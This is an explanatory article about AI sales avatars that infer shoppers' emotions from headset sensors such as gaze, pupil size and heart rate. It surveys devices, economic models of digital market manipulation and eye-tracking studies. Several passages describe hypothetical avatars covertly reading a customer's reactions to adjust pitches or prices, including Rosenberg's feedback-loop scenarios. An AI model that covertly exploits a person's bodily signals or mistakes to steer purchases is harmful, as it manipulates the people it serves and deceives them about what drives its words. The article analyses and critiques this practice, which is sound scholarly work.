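# Sales avatars that use biometric and emotional data to persuade

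## What a sales avatar is and what it can sense

A sales avatar is a computer-generated character, driven by artificial intelligence, that talks with a shopper to sell something. It has a face and usually a voice. It may appear on an ordinary screen, in a virtual-reality (VR) headset, which replaces the wearer's view of the room, or in augmented-reality (AR) headsets and glasses, which add digital objects to that view. Immersive commerce means shopping in VR or through AR devices. VR and AR devices have cameras and motion sensors close to the wearer's body so that the picture can follow head movements and the wearer can control menus with their eyes and hands. A seller's software could use the same sensors to track how a customer reacts to the goods, the price and the pitch.

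Suppose a woman wants a sofa. At home she puts on a headset that shows her own living room, and a grey three-seater appears against the wall at full size, with an avatar next to it. The avatar asks who will be using the sofa. She mentions two children and a dog, so it talks about washable covers. Then it names the price, 1,900 euros. "Hm, nice," she says. Meanwhile, she has glanced at the price label three times, her pupils have widened a little and her head has moved back a few centimetres. The avatar stops talking about covers and brings up monthly instalments.

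That change of subject took five parts. Sensors in the headset recorded her eyes, head and voice. Inference software turned the recordings into an estimate, something like "attention on the price, tension up". Emotion inference means guessing what someone feels from bodily measurements like these. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, then chose the words. It can take the estimate as a line of text, alongside the conversation transcript and the seller's instructions. A speech synthesiser spoke the words, and graphics software drew the face and moved the lips in time. Real-time adaptation means changing a pitch during the conversation because of what the sensors recorded. Without the sensors and the inference software, the avatar would be a chatbot with a face, and it would probably have kept talking about washable covers.

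The inference software has to represent feelings in a form it can process. Lin, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality*, a review of 82 headset systems that work with bodily data, describe two common schemes. Paul Ekman's sorts feelings into six basic emotions: fear, anger, joy, sadness, disgust and surprise. James Russell's places a feeling on two scales, arousal (from calm to activated) and valence (from unpleasant to pleasant). A seller would mostly want to know the valence, but many sensors mostly measure arousal. Lin and colleagues note that a raised heart rate may mean anxiety in a therapy session and excitement in a game.

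### The signals

**Gaze** is the direction in which the eyes point. In most headsets that record it, small cameras film each eye and software finds the pupil in the picture, according to *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* (Adhanom, MacNeilage and Folmer, 2023). The two commercial systems for which the paper gives figures take 100 and 200 pictures a second. An eye typically rests on one spot for 200 to 300 milliseconds before it jumps, so even the slower system takes at least 20 pictures of a typical rest. Where the eye rests shows what has the shopper's attention, but not why. The wearer usually has to calibrate the system first by staring at between five and sixteen small targets in turn. This gives her good reason to know that the headset follows her eyes, but not necessarily that a shop might do so too.

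Eye tracking is moderately precise. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues, 2023) reports two tests of one headset, the HTC Vive Pro Eye, that found average errors of 1.08 and 1.23 degrees. At a distance of two metres, that is about four centimetres, so the tracker can distinguish a glance at a sofa's armrest from one at its cushion, but can't distinguish one line of small print from the next. Spectacles made the measurements worse. Eye movements reach the software after a delay of tens of milliseconds, which hardly matters in a conversation.

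**Pupil size** can be measured from the same kind of pictures. The pupil ranges from about two to eight millimetres wide, and light accounts for most of the variation. Mental effort and arousal also widen it, usually by half a millimetre or less. A shopper whose pupils grow while looking at a sofa may like it, may be calculating the monthly payments, or may have looked from a white wall to a dark cushion. VR headsets have an advantage over webcams because they supply nearly all the light that reaches the eye, so software can subtract part of its effect.

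**Facial movement** means the contraction of muscles around the brows, eyes and mouth. A camera tracks it at thirty or more pictures a second, or electrodes on the skin pick up the muscles' electrical activity. People also smile on purpose, for example out of politeness. A headset hides the upper half of the face from a camera across the room, so the maker has to put sensors in the headset.

**The voice** reaches the system through a microphone, which the avatar already needs for conversation. Speech software commonly samples the sound 16,000 times a second and can use the samples to measure pitch, loudness, speed and the length of pauses. All of these vary with breathing and with tension in the larynx, both of which change with excitement or a cold.

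**Head motion** data comes from inertial measurement units, chips that combine accelerometers with gyroscopes and take readings hundreds of times a second. VR cannot work without them. They register a nod, a step towards the sofa or a recoil from the price, along with every movement unrelated to the sofa or its price.

**Heart rate** is usually measured by a watch, which shines light into the skin and detects how much comes back. The amount dips with each pulse of blood. Exertion, coffee, fear and pleasure all raise the rate. The heart beats only a little more than once a second, so a change takes several seconds to show. Heart rate variability, the unevenness of the gaps between beats, tends to fall under stress, but a usable figure takes a minute or more of recording, and the conversation may have moved to another topic by then.

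**Skin conductance** sensors pass a tiny current between two electrodes on the skin. The current flows more easily when the sweat glands open, which happens when the body's fight-or-flight system becomes active. The response begins one to three seconds after the trigger, so a few readings a second are enough. Skin conductance tracks arousal but shows very little about whether it is pleasant.

Measuring **brain activity** requires electrodes on the head, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). EEG records the combined electrical activity of large groups of nerve cells hundreds of times a second. Eye and jaw movements easily obscure this signal.

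Researchers and headset makers have favoured different signals. Among the 82 systems from 2013 to 2025 that Lin and colleagues reviewed, 35 used heart rate, 35 used EEG and 19 used breathing rate. Two used pupil size and one used gaze fixation, while 13 more tracked the eyes with electrodes. (The review left out systems that ran on gestures and similar behaviour, so it undercounts those.) A shopper's headset is most likely to record movement and voice, and in more expensive models the eyes. Much of the laboratory experience with emotion-aware headsets therefore concerns signals that a furniture shop could not get from the headset alone.

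### What current devices record

A shop's access to these signals depends first on which headset the customer is wearing. Apple and Samsung (2026) list nearly the same sensors for the Vision Pro and the Galaxy XR, including four eye-tracking cameras in each. Qualcomm, which makes the Galaxy XR's processor, also advertises face tracking. Not all cheaper headsets have cameras for the eyes. PC Gamer's *Valve announces the Steam Frame* lists six cameras each for Valve's headset and the Meta Quest 3, but only Valve's has any for the eyes. The Steam Frame went on sale in September 2026, at $1,059 for the smaller model, according to *Steam Frame Specs* (2026).

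Newer devices are sensing more about their users. The Pico Space Pro, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, tracks eyes, face and body and weighs 264 grams, about half as much as a Quest 3, according to 凤凰网's report from the Beijing launch, *字节跳动旗下头显PICO Space Pro发布* (2026). It is on sale only in China so far, but Hayden expects it to cost more than $2,000 elsewhere in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year* (2026). Meta's next device, the VR Glasses, replaces the controller with eye and hand tracking, which Bell much preferred in *Meta VR Glasses hands-on* (2026). It will cost $1,300 and arrive in spring 2027, according to Takahashi's *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing* (2026).

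| Device | Relevant sensors | Signals they can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro (M5) | Four eye cameras, face-scanning depth camera, four motion sensors, six microphones | Gaze, pupil, head and hand motion, voice |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Four eye cameras, five motion sensors, six microphones | Gaze, pupil, facial movement, head and hand motion, voice |
| Valve Steam Frame | Two eye cameras, four outward cameras | Gaze, pupil, head motion, voice |
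| Pico Space Pro (China) | Eye, face and body tracking | Gaze, facial movement, head and body motion, voice |
| Meta Quest 3 | Six cameras, none for the eyes | Head and hand motion, voice |
| Snap SPECS (AR glasses) | Outward cameras, hand tracking | Head and hand motion, voice, the scene in front of the wearer |
| Typical smartwatch | Optical pulse sensor, motion sensor; skin electrodes in some | Heart rate and its variability, arm motion, sometimes skin conductance |
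| Typical laptop | Webcam, microphone | Facial movement, rough gaze, voice, a pulse estimate from tiny changes in skin colour |

The right-hand column describes the hardware. Each device maker sets its own rules on whether a shop's app can access the eye cameras' output.

Accessories, such as a watch worn with the headset, can fill some of the gaps. *PiEEG XR* (Castillo, 2026) describes a face cushion for the Quest 3 that contains ten electrodes and costs £499 on Kickstarter, but few people seem likely to wear one to shop. Customers will own eye cameras whether or not sellers use them, because the cameras are useful for more than shopping. A headset that tracks the wearer's gaze can draw only the spot they are looking at in full detail, which saves up to 50 to 70 per cent of the computing work in the studies that Adhanom and colleagues cite.

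### Profile, words and body

Sellers can tailor a pitch to a customer using three kinds of information. The first is a stored profile of what the seller knew before the conversation, such as her past orders, postcode, age and the sofas she looked at last week. The second is what she chooses to say during the conversation, such as that she has children and a dog. The third is her bodily reactions while she listens, such as looking at the price three times.

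An avatar can use all of these at once, but evidence about one does not apply to the others. A chatbot that knows someone's age and politics is working from a profile. If it picks up on an objection, it is working from words. Most of what people call "personalised" AI uses one or both of these, and neither requires a sensor. The shopper has less control over her bodily reactions than over her words. She chose to mention the dog, but her eye movements are only partly voluntary, which is why Bozkir and colleagues regard eye movements as a more objective record of behaviour than a questionnaire. She can correct an avatar that has misheard her, but not an inference that never comes up in the conversation. If the seller keeps a record of her reactions, they become part of her profile on the next visit.

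Games can already adapt to signals from a player's body. HeartFortress, one of the systems in Lin and colleagues' review, slows the enemies down when the player's heart rate is high. When skin conductance indicates that arousal is falling, the game sends more enemies, spread over a wider area. Of the players who tried it, 90 per cent noticed the changes in the number of enemies and 70 per cent noticed the changes in speed. A sales avatar would respond to the customer's body in the same way by changing what it says, and a switch from covers to instalments is presumably harder to notice.

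### Two meanings of "biometric data"

In everyday use, biometric data are any measurements of the body, including heart rate and gaze. Much privacy law defines the term more narrowly. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, the term covers only data that come from technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics and that make it possible to uniquely identify that person or confirm their unique identity.

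The Vision Pro uses the wearer's eyes in ways that fit both meanings of "biometric". Its Optic ID feature recognises the wearer by the texture of the iris, which Bozkir and colleagues compare to a fingerprint, and the wearer can use it to approve App Store purchases. That is biometric data by any definition. A log showing that the wearer looked at a price label three times is biometric in the everyday sense, but may fall outside the legal one if nobody uses it to identify her. Eye movements alone can reveal a person's identity, gender and sexual preferences, according to Bozkir and colleagues, so a log made to track attention can later be used to identify someone. "Bodily signals" is the safer term for the measurements because it leaves the legal question open.

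### What is on sale and what is still a projection

The parts a sales avatar needs to hold a conversation are on the market. GPT-Live, a voice model that OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time and handles interruptions. A face is easy to add. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, built a program that puts an animated character in front of an ordinary commercial voice service, and the same code worked with ChatGPT and Grok. The character moves its mouth to the sound of the AI's voice and never opens the microphone, so it senses nothing about the user. Grok's developer, xAI, has offered animated companions to paying subscribers since July 2025.

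The display hardware is also on the market. Snap began shipping its SPECS glasses on 3 December 2026, and they run continuous AR for just under an hour per charge, according to GeekRadar's *Snap SPECS start shipping. Continuous AR lasts about an hour* (2026). They cost $2,195. Advertisers are already following the product, according to Rijo's *Explaining Specs* (2026).

An avatar that suggests paying in instalments because a customer's pupils widened is still a projection. Some research systems come close to parts of it, such as MiRA, a mixed-reality agent for shooting games that Lin and colleagues say responds to the player's bodily signals. They list games, medicine, training, education, collaboration and other fields, including art and architecture, as uses for such systems, but not shopping. No known study combines an avatar, live sensing, an AI that chooses its own words and a purchase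 with real money.

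## Why reading a customer's reactions might make selling more effective

An avatar that changes the subject when a customer's pupils widen will sell more only if the new subject suits her better. Louis Rosenberg, a virtual-reality pioneer and chief scientist of Unanimous AI, has argued for years that such avatars will sell more. He applied for a patent on "conversational advertising" in 2005 and now wants regulators to ban this kind of selling.

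### A feedback loop around the shopper

In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), Rosenberg describes a process that he says people usually just call a conversation. An AI agent tries to influence someone, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to have more effect, and repeats.

He compares the loop to a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual one, and the thermostat turns the heat up or down to close the gap. In a sales conversation, the sponsor's goal is the set temperature, cameras and microphones are the thermometer, the AI agent is the thermostat, and the customer is the house. In the sofa example, the goal is a sale at 1,900 euros, and if the customer still seems tense after the switch to instalments, the avatar tries something else.

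Adjusting a sales pitch to a customer's reactions is harder than controlling a house's temperature with a thermostat. A thermostat measures the temperature the homeowner wants to control, whereas a headset measures the customer's pupils and the seller wants a purchase. The effect of a pitch is also less predictable than that of a heater, since talk of instalments may make a customer warier. And because the customer buys once or not at all, only the end of the conversation shows whether the avatar's adjustments were bringing a sale closer. For the adjustments to help, the bodily signal has to show which pitch would suit the customer, and the pitches have to differ enough for the choice to matter.

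In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg argues that software can read faces better than human salespeople because it can detect fleeting expressions, changes in blood flow under the skin and small changes in pupil size that a person would miss. He also describes a system that learns over many conversations whether someone is swayed by facts, emotional appeals or the fear of missing out. He cites a 2024 experiment in which people who debated GPT-4 had 81.7 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. But GPT-4 could not see their faces, so the experiment is evidence that its words can persuade and did not test whether sensing reactions helps.

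Rosenberg calls sales avatars "virtual spokespeople", and they don't have to address the customer directly. In *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (2023), he imagines a man in a virtual coffeehouse who overhears a couple praising their new car. The couple are avatars placed there by an advertiser. When the man's pupils widen at the mention of horsepower, the couple say more about performance. When his blood pressure rises at the self-driving features, they drop the subject. Rosenberg takes wide pupils as a sign of interest and raised blood pressure as a sign of dislike, but either could mean the opposite, so the couple might have dropped the feature that excited the man most.

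Since 2023 Rosenberg has paid more attention to glasses that people might wear all day. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he also describes avatars that change their looks, accent and manner for each customer, and shops where the aisle with the expensive goods seems brighter to that customer alone. He lists seven advantages that the agent has over her. One is emotional, because the agent can read her face but she learns nothing from its fabricated one. Another is continuity, since the platform can remember what worked on her while she thinks she is meeting a new character each time. The other five are the agent's knowledge of her, its general knowledge, its training in tactics, its intelligence and the authority that people grant it. In an essay, Rosenberg (2026) compares such an assistant to a prosthetic, because the wearer may not be able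 to tell whether she, the AI or a sponsor is in control.

Rosenberg argues for all this but reports no experiment of his own. He writes that using the loop to upsell customers is no threat to society, and he worries more about its use for propaganda.

### What a signal is worth

In an invented example, half of a shop's customers respond to reassurance ("you can send it back") and half to urgency ("the offer ends on Sunday"). The right pitch sells to 12 per cent of customers and the wrong one to 6 per cent. An avatar that guesses which pitch to use would sell to 9 per cent, while one that always read the customer correctly would sell to 12 per cent.

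Now suppose that a bodily signal identifies the right pitch with probability q. The avatar sells to 12 per cent of the customers it reads correctly and 6 per cent of the others, so its overall rate, in per cent, is

12q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 6q.

| Probability that the signal is right (q) | Customers who buy | Extra sales per 100,000 customers, compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a guess) | 9.0% | 0 |
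| 0.6 | 9.6% | 600 |
| 0.8 | 10.8% | 1,800 |
| 1.0 | 12.0% | 3,000 |

Even a poor signal could therefore pay. At 1,900 euros a sofa, 600 extra sales bring in 1.14 million euros.

A conversation also gives the avatar several chances to read the customer. Suppose it takes five readings, each right with probability 0.6, and follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least three readings are right is

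10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Sales rise to 10.1 per cent, which is nearly double the gain from a single reading.

The errors probably won't be independent, though. A customer whose resting face looks tense will look tense in all five readings. In the extreme case, the software always reads 60 per cent of customers correctly and always misreads the other 40 per cent. Each reading is still right 60 per cent of the time, but the five always agree, so the majority is no better than one reading and sales fall back to 9.6 per cent.

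In a milder case, the software is right 80 per cent of the time about half of the customers and 40 per cent of the time about the rest, so the average is again 60 per cent. Taking five readings raises its accuracy to 94 per cent for the first group but lowers it to 32 per cent for the second. Overall, it is right 63 per cent of the time and sells to 9.8 per cent of customers. Adding sensors may not help much either, because signals that all track arousal can all be wrong at once.

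The example also overstates the sensors' value by comparing them with a guess. If 70 per cent of customers respond to reassurance, an avatar that reassures everyone sells to 10.2 per cent with no sensors at all. A signal that is right 60 per cent of the time can't improve on this. Out of 100 customers, it will point to urgency for 46, of whom 28 want reassurance, so the avatar does best to ignore it. The signal would also add nothing if the customer's own words already revealed the right pitch 70 per cent of the time, because a signal helps only if it is strong enough to change what the avatar would otherwise have said.

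### Finding each buyer's mistakes

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described a commercial motive for this kind of selling in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). He built on Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar's 1999 argument that companies will exploit any predictable mistake consumers make. For example, a price of $9.99 works on people who see it as closer to $9 than to $10, but a shop has to show that price to everyone, including people who don't make the mistake. Calo added that a company that deals with its customers through a screen can find out which mistakes each of them makes, and when.

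A company could search millions of transactions for moments when people depart from their usual behaviour in a way that earns it money. In one of Calo's illustrations, people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, and a jeweller can profit from this without knowing why. The company could then fit its pitch to the person, a technique called persuasion profiling. Someone who follows the crowd would see toothpaste advertised as a best seller, while someone who worries about scarcity would read that supplies are limited. The company is again choosing between reassurance and urgency, but it bases the choice on purchase records instead of sensor data.

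Calo used the phrase "the systemization of the personal" for combining a salesperson's attention to the individual with an advertising platform's reach. A good salesperson can size up one customer, but has limited information and can't redesign the shop for that customer. Advertising platforms reach millions of people, but when Calo wrote, they mostly matched products to people and gave each person much the same pitch.

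Calo's argument assumes that people's mistakes are regular enough to show up in data, that they differ from person to person, and that the seller gains when the buyer gets it wrong. He concluded that under those conditions some people will pay more than they otherwise would or buy things they don't need. Others will spend time and money protecting themselves, for instance by comparing prices in several browsers. When buyer and seller want the same thing, such as a sofa that fits through the door, the seller's knowledge of these mistakes helps the buyer. Calo admitted that he was speculating to a degree, and that the effects of market manipulation had so far been marginal.

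### When better knowledge helps the buyer, and when it hurts

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out which of the two will happen. In the model, a single platform offers a buyer one product at a time, which is either good, worth 1 to her, or bad, worth 0. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults don't show for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ (rho), after which bad news about the product arrives at a rate γ (gamma). Good products never produce bad news, so the longer she uses a product without any, the more confident she becomes that it is good. The platform charges exactly what she expects the product to be worth.

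Without AI, the platform and the buyer know equally little about the products. The platform offers whichever one she thinks is most likely to be good, and switches to the next when bad news about it arrives. With AI, the platform has learned from similar customers which products look good at first, and the buyer doesn't realise that it knows this.

In an invented example, a woman is choosing between two face creams on subscription. She gives each an even chance of being good, and knows that half of all bad creams, and no good ones, have a gloss that hides their faults. The platform knows that cream A is glossy, and therefore bad, and that cream B is not, which raises B's chance of being good to two-thirds. If gloss fades quickly, the platform does better to offer B. If gloss lasts almost forever, A is more profitable, because she never sees its faults and the price she is willing to pay climbs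 from 0.50 towards 0.67, even though the cream is worth nothing. B is less profitable in that case because it has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and its faults would soon show.

The platform's knowledge raises its profit whether gloss is brief or lasting, but buyers benefit when gloss is brief and lose when it lasts. When gloss lasts, a wider range of products can hurt buyers further because the platform has more chances to find a glossy one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for a range that is already large enough and for products that initially look about equally promising to the buyer.

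The model leaves out returns and rival platforms. It fits subscriptions and mobile games better than sofas, which people buy once and can often return. In the model, the platform learns about gloss from other people's purchases, page visits and reviews, not from the buyer's body. A sales avatar might measure the buyer's reaction more directly, for example by tracking a gaze that keeps going back to the sofa's colour and never reaches the frame. Makhdoumi says in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that platforms can predict what drives impulse buying and may use it for gain.

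### Prices that follow a mood

A seller that can read a customer's reactions could change the price instead of the pitch. Calo imagines a company that charges a woman more for flowers because she has just had a fight with her spouse. Such emotion-based pricing is a theoretical possibility. The opportunity may last only a few hours, whereas ordinary personalised pricing can rely on more stable facts, such as her income.

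*Personalised Pricing* (2025) gives three conditions for charging people different prices. The seller must be able to tell customers apart, have enough market power to charge more than its costs, and be confident that customers won't resell to one another. The sensors would help the seller tell customers apart. Resale is unlikely to be a problem for something like a sofa, which is awkward to resell, but the seller is less likely to have market power if another shop in the same headset sells a similar one.

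Misreading a customer loses the shop more money when it is setting a price than when it is choosing a pitch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sofa costs the shop 1,200 euros, and that half of its customers would pay up to 1,900 and the other half up to 1,600. The best single price is 1,600, because everyone buys and the shop earns 400 euros per customer. With perfect readings, it could charge each customer their maximum and earn an average of 550. If the readings are right with probability q, the average is 200 + 350q, which is 480 euros at q = 0.8 but only 410 at q = 0.6. If q is below about 0.57, the shop would earn more by charging everyone 1,600, because it would otherwise quote 1,900 to too many customers who won't pay that much and leave without buying.

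Those people lose too, since they would have bought the sofa at 1,600. But if the single price had been 1,900, some of them would have gained from a discount. Calo accepts that the effects are mixed.

The customer can also leave before the seller has learned much. *Protecting Consumers Against Personalized Pricing* (2020) models a purchase as a series of steps. At each step the shopper learns more about what the product is worth to her and reveals more to the seller, and she can stop at any time. In a headset, examining a sofa reveals her interest in it. A shopper who knows this has a reason to look less closely, which leaves her worse off even if the price never changes.

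### Where the theory could fail

A customer's mood may help a seller predict a sale without helping the seller decide what to say. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), AI models acting out emotions haggled with one another in 36 pairings of buyer and seller. The buyer's emotion affected the number of deals more than the seller's did. In the most successful pairings, happy buyers closed about a third of their deals, whether the seller acted surprised (34.2 per cent), neutral (33.0) or sad (31.6). A seller who used a camera to recognise a happy buyer would know that a sale was more likely, but would learn little about which manner to adopt. The seller's manner did matter on average, with angry sellers closing 6 per cent of deals and surprised ones 18 per cent, but a shop does not need sensors to avoid using angry avatars. The buyers were AI models following instructions, so real customers might behave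 differently.

A shop could test whether reading reactions helps it sell by reading each customer's reaction and choosing the pitch at random. If an urgent pitch works better on everyone, or on nobody, the readings are useless for choosing between pitches, however well they predict who will buy. A stricter test uses a yoked control, a comparison group whose avatar receives another customer's signals. Both avatars then change the subject equally often, but only one responds to its own customer. The accuracy of the readings limits what either test could find. One experiment with heart rate and pupil size has started to examine how people respond to an agent that adapts to them.

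Small differences between pitches would make the gain hard to detect. With two equally common types of customer, the gain over guessing is (q − 0.5) times the difference in sales between the right and the wrong pitch. In the first example this is 0.1 × 6, or 0.6 percentage points. If the right pitch sells to 12 per cent of customers and the wrong one to 11, the same signal adds only 0.1 points. Even the larger gain, from 9 to 9.6 per cent, would take about 37,000 customers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A rise to 10.8 per cent would take about 4,300. Big retailers can run trials of that size, but most university laboratories can't, so a laboratory study that finds no effect on purchases may have been too small.

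Buyers may also learn. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that their result depends on a buyer who draws no conclusions from what the platform offers. If she took any offer other than her favourite as a warning, the platform could not use what it knows. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* likewise treats buyers discovering and correcting their mistake as equivalent to the gloss fading quickly. A shopper who knows that the price depends on her face might frown to get a discount, though her pupils would be harder to control. Researchers can test some of this by telling half of the participants about the sensors and inviting everyone back for several visits. Acemoglu and colleagues list as an open question whether people would still be on their guard after years of such shopping.

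Returns could wipe out the gain. If customers send back 10 per cent of the sofas that a guessing avatar sells, the shop keeps 8.1 sales per 100 customers. An avatar that sells to 9.6 per cent of customers does no better if they send back 15.6 per cent of the sofas. Urgency seems especially likely to produce sales that people regret. Shops already record refunds, repeat visits and complaints, so a trial that runs past the return period can measure all three. It can't measure how people would react if the practice became public. *Personalised Pricing* suggests that fear of such a reaction is one reason some sellers don't vary their prices.

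Competition could either discourage or encourage the use of these sensors. A rival might attract customers by promising a shop without them, and Acemoglu and colleagues favour helping new platforms that can make such promises credible. Hanson and Kysar, whom Calo follows here, expected that if exploiting customers' mistakes pays, companies that refuse to do it will lose ground to those that don't. The outcome depends largely on whether customers can tell which shops use sensors. An experiment can show which shop people choose once they know about the sensors, but nobody can observe how rival sellers respond until several of them are using the technique.

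## What bodily signals reveal about a shopper

The gain from a sales avatar's sensors depends on how often they help it choose the right pitch. Researchers have mostly tested an easier question, whether software can infer from a shopper's eyes and movements what she will choose, what she came for, when she wants help or what kind of person she is. In nearly all of these studies, people shop in a laboratory while sensors record them. The researchers train a program to match patterns in some of the recordings to the right answers, then test it on the rest. The program's accuracy means little unless readers also know how often a guess would have been right.

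### What she will choose

People look more and more at the option they are about to choose, so software can often predict a choice before the shopper announces it. Psychologists call this the gaze cascade effect (Weiß, 2024, *Adaptive user assistance in virtual reality shopping*). Researchers have studied decisions through eye movements for about 20 years, according to *STARE* (2025), and have recently turned to deep learning.

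Unger, Tuzhilin and Wedel (2024), in *Predicting consumer choice from raw eye-movement data*, recorded the eye movements of 112 people choosing among four laptops. Their program, RETINA, used five seconds of this data to predict the choice with an accuracy above 70 per cent, well before people had decided. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Always naming the most popular laptop would be right more often unless the choices were evenly spread, so RETINA's advantage depends on that spread.

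RETINA uses only gaze coordinates. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore who heard Tuzhilin present it, noted that it uses no information about what is at those coordinates. Older methods required someone to mark out the products and sort the eye movements first, which took a lot of work. By January 2024, the researchers were working with at least one company, according to Maryland Smith Research (2024).

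An avatar that could tell after five seconds which laptop a shopper favored could start praising that laptop or a more expensive one. RETINA only made predictions, so its accuracy shows how well gaze predicts a choice that nobody is trying to change. None of the other programs in this section tried to change a shopper's choice either.

Predicting a choice among four laptops on a web page is also easier than predicting one from a full shelf. Weiß reports an experiment in which 132 students in VR headsets each picked a muesli eight or ten times from shelves of 24. Each student received one of the chosen packets and paid for it out of their participation fee, so the choices had real consequences. A program used the students' gaze to predict whether they would choose a healthy muesli, meaning one whose packet advertised reduced or no sugar or fat. Only about 15 per cent of the choices were healthy.

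Using data from seconds 4 to 24 of each decision, the best model caught 14 of the 17 healthy choices in the test. It also wrongly flagged 33 unhealthy choices as healthy, so only 30 per cent of its flags were right. Overall it was right about 65 per cent of the time, whereas a program that always answered "unhealthy" would have been right more than 80 per cent of the time. Weiß had deliberately tuned the model to accept false alarms, because it was meant to nudge people towards healthy food and a wasted nudge does little harm. When a model could use up to 45 seconds of data, about half of its flags were right, but it missed six of the 17 healthy choices.

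Both results probably overstate how well the program works. Weiß tried 4,990 combinations of time window and step size and reported the best ones. With only 17 healthy choices to find, the best results from so many attempts are bound to be partly luck. Choices by the same student could also appear in both the training data and the test data, so the program may partly have recognised people it had seen before. Real shops have returning customers too, but they could learn more about those customers' taste in muesli from receipts than from bodily signals.

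### What she came for

Pfeiffer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Tracking-Based Classification of Information Search Behavior Using Machine Learning*, tested whether eye movements can show if a shopper is looking for something in particular or browsing. In the first experiment, 29 students stood in a room with images projected on its walls, facing a virtual shelf of 24 mueslis. Some had to find a muesli for a friend who likes raisins, dislikes chocolate and wants few calories, and only one packet fitted. The others had to get an overview of the range and then buy what they liked. In the second experiment, 20 customers of a real supermarket wore eye-tracking glasses and did both kinds of task, with muesli, cereal, marmalade and tea.

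The program distinguished the two kinds of search with an average accuracy of 80 per cent in the virtual shop and 85 per cent in the supermarket, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. After only 15 seconds, the figures were 70 and 75 per cent. Pfeiffer and colleagues also report about 90 per cent for a version that uses a different set of measures for each second, but that figure is less convincing because they chose each set by looking at which had done best.

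Two simple measures largely distinguished shoppers with a goal from browsers: the number of products they looked at and how much their glances varied in length. A shopper with a goal skips most of the shelf, scans the rest with short glances and then reads a label at length. A browser looks at more products, and her glances are more similar in length. Software can measure both patterns without data on what the products are.

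The instructions may have helped the program. Pfeiffer and colleagues admit that telling people to get an overview more or less tells them to look at many products. They also note that real shoppers can have only a partial goal, or switch from one kind of search to the other. In the virtual shop, each student did the same kind of task twice. The researchers seem to have held back one recording at a time for testing, so the program could have learned from the same student's other recording, which had the same correct answer. The supermarket result, which was the better of the two, is less open to this objection because each customer did both kinds of task.

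This prediction has the clearest connection to a pitch of any in this section. In another study by Pfeiffer and colleagues, people who were browsing valued recommendations, special offers and discounts, while people with a goal preferred filters and an adviser that asked about their needs before suggesting anything. Pfeiffer and colleagues propose that a shop could offer coupons to browsers, send a virtual sales agent when a shopper's gaze suggests she needs help, and judge price sensitivity by how early and how often she looks at price tags, as with the three glances at the sofa's price label.

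An avatar could just ask a shopper whether she is looking for anything, as shop assistants do. Pfeiffer and colleagues respond that answering questions takes effort, and that people can hardly hide their interests from an eye tracker. The first point seems weak when the avatar is already talking to her. The second matters mainly to a seller who expects that she would rather not reveal her interests.

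### When she wants help

Shop assistants need to approach customers before they leave, but not so early that they annoy them. In *Consumer Decisions in Virtual Commerce*, Weiß and Pfeiffer (2024) tried to find the right moment by measuring mental effort. They gave 50 people, all but one of them students, a headset with eye-tracking cameras and electrodes that recorded heart activity.

The participants began with 30-second exercises at three levels of difficulty. In the easy version they followed one of five moving balls. In the medium version they also added up numbers that appeared on the wall, and in the hard version they also counted how often a spinning logo changed direction. A program learned to tell the three levels apart with 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It recognised the easy exercise 90 per cent of the time and the hard one 63 per cent of the time.

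Each participant then chose either a 3D printer or a washing powder. Afterwards they watched a video of the decision from their own point of view and marked the moments when they would have liked automated help, such as a product comparison, or a human seller appearing as an avatar. No avatar actually appeared. Weiß and Pfeiffer ran their program on the 30 seconds before each marked moment and, for comparison, on the 30 seconds before that.

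| Stretch of the recording | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 seconds before automated help | 0 people | 11 | 39 |
| The 30 seconds before that | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| Last 30 seconds before the avatar | 0 | 6 | 44 |
| The 30 seconds before that | 1 | 11 | 38 |

The result looks almost perfect for automated help, since effort jumped just before people wanted it. But the program was no use for the avatar, because effort was already high in the earlier stretch and stayed high.

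A simpler explanation for the jump is that the program may have detected only that people had begun to shop. On average, people wanted automated help 103 seconds into the task, but the times varied so much (the standard deviation was 107 seconds) that many probably picked a moment in the first minute. For them, the earlier stretch would have started before they reached the products. People wanted the avatar later, after 148 seconds on average, so both stretches were more likely to fall within the shopping itself, which would explain why the difference disappeared.

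Weiß and Pfeiffer conclude that a shopper's effort alone should not determine when a human-run avatar approaches. Their study did not test AI avatars, but one that walks up and talks is more like a human-run avatar than like a comparison table.

The most useful measures described how fast and for how long the eyes jumped from one spot to another. The best pupil measure ranked 30th in importance. Heart data added little, with the best heart measure ranking 51st. Weiß and Pfeiffer note that 30 seconds is too short for many heart measures.

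### What kind of person she is

By some estimates, impulsive buying accounts for 39 per cent of purchases, which gives sellers a reason to identify impulsive shoppers. Moghaddasi, Marín-Morales and colleagues (2021), in *Recognition of Customers' Impulsivity from Behavioral Patterns in Virtual Reality*, looked for impulsive shoppers among 57 people with an average age of 25. They first walked around a six-by-six-metre virtual shop for up to five minutes without buying anything. Then they bought crisps on a budget of 5 euros and a pair of trainers on a budget of 180 euros.

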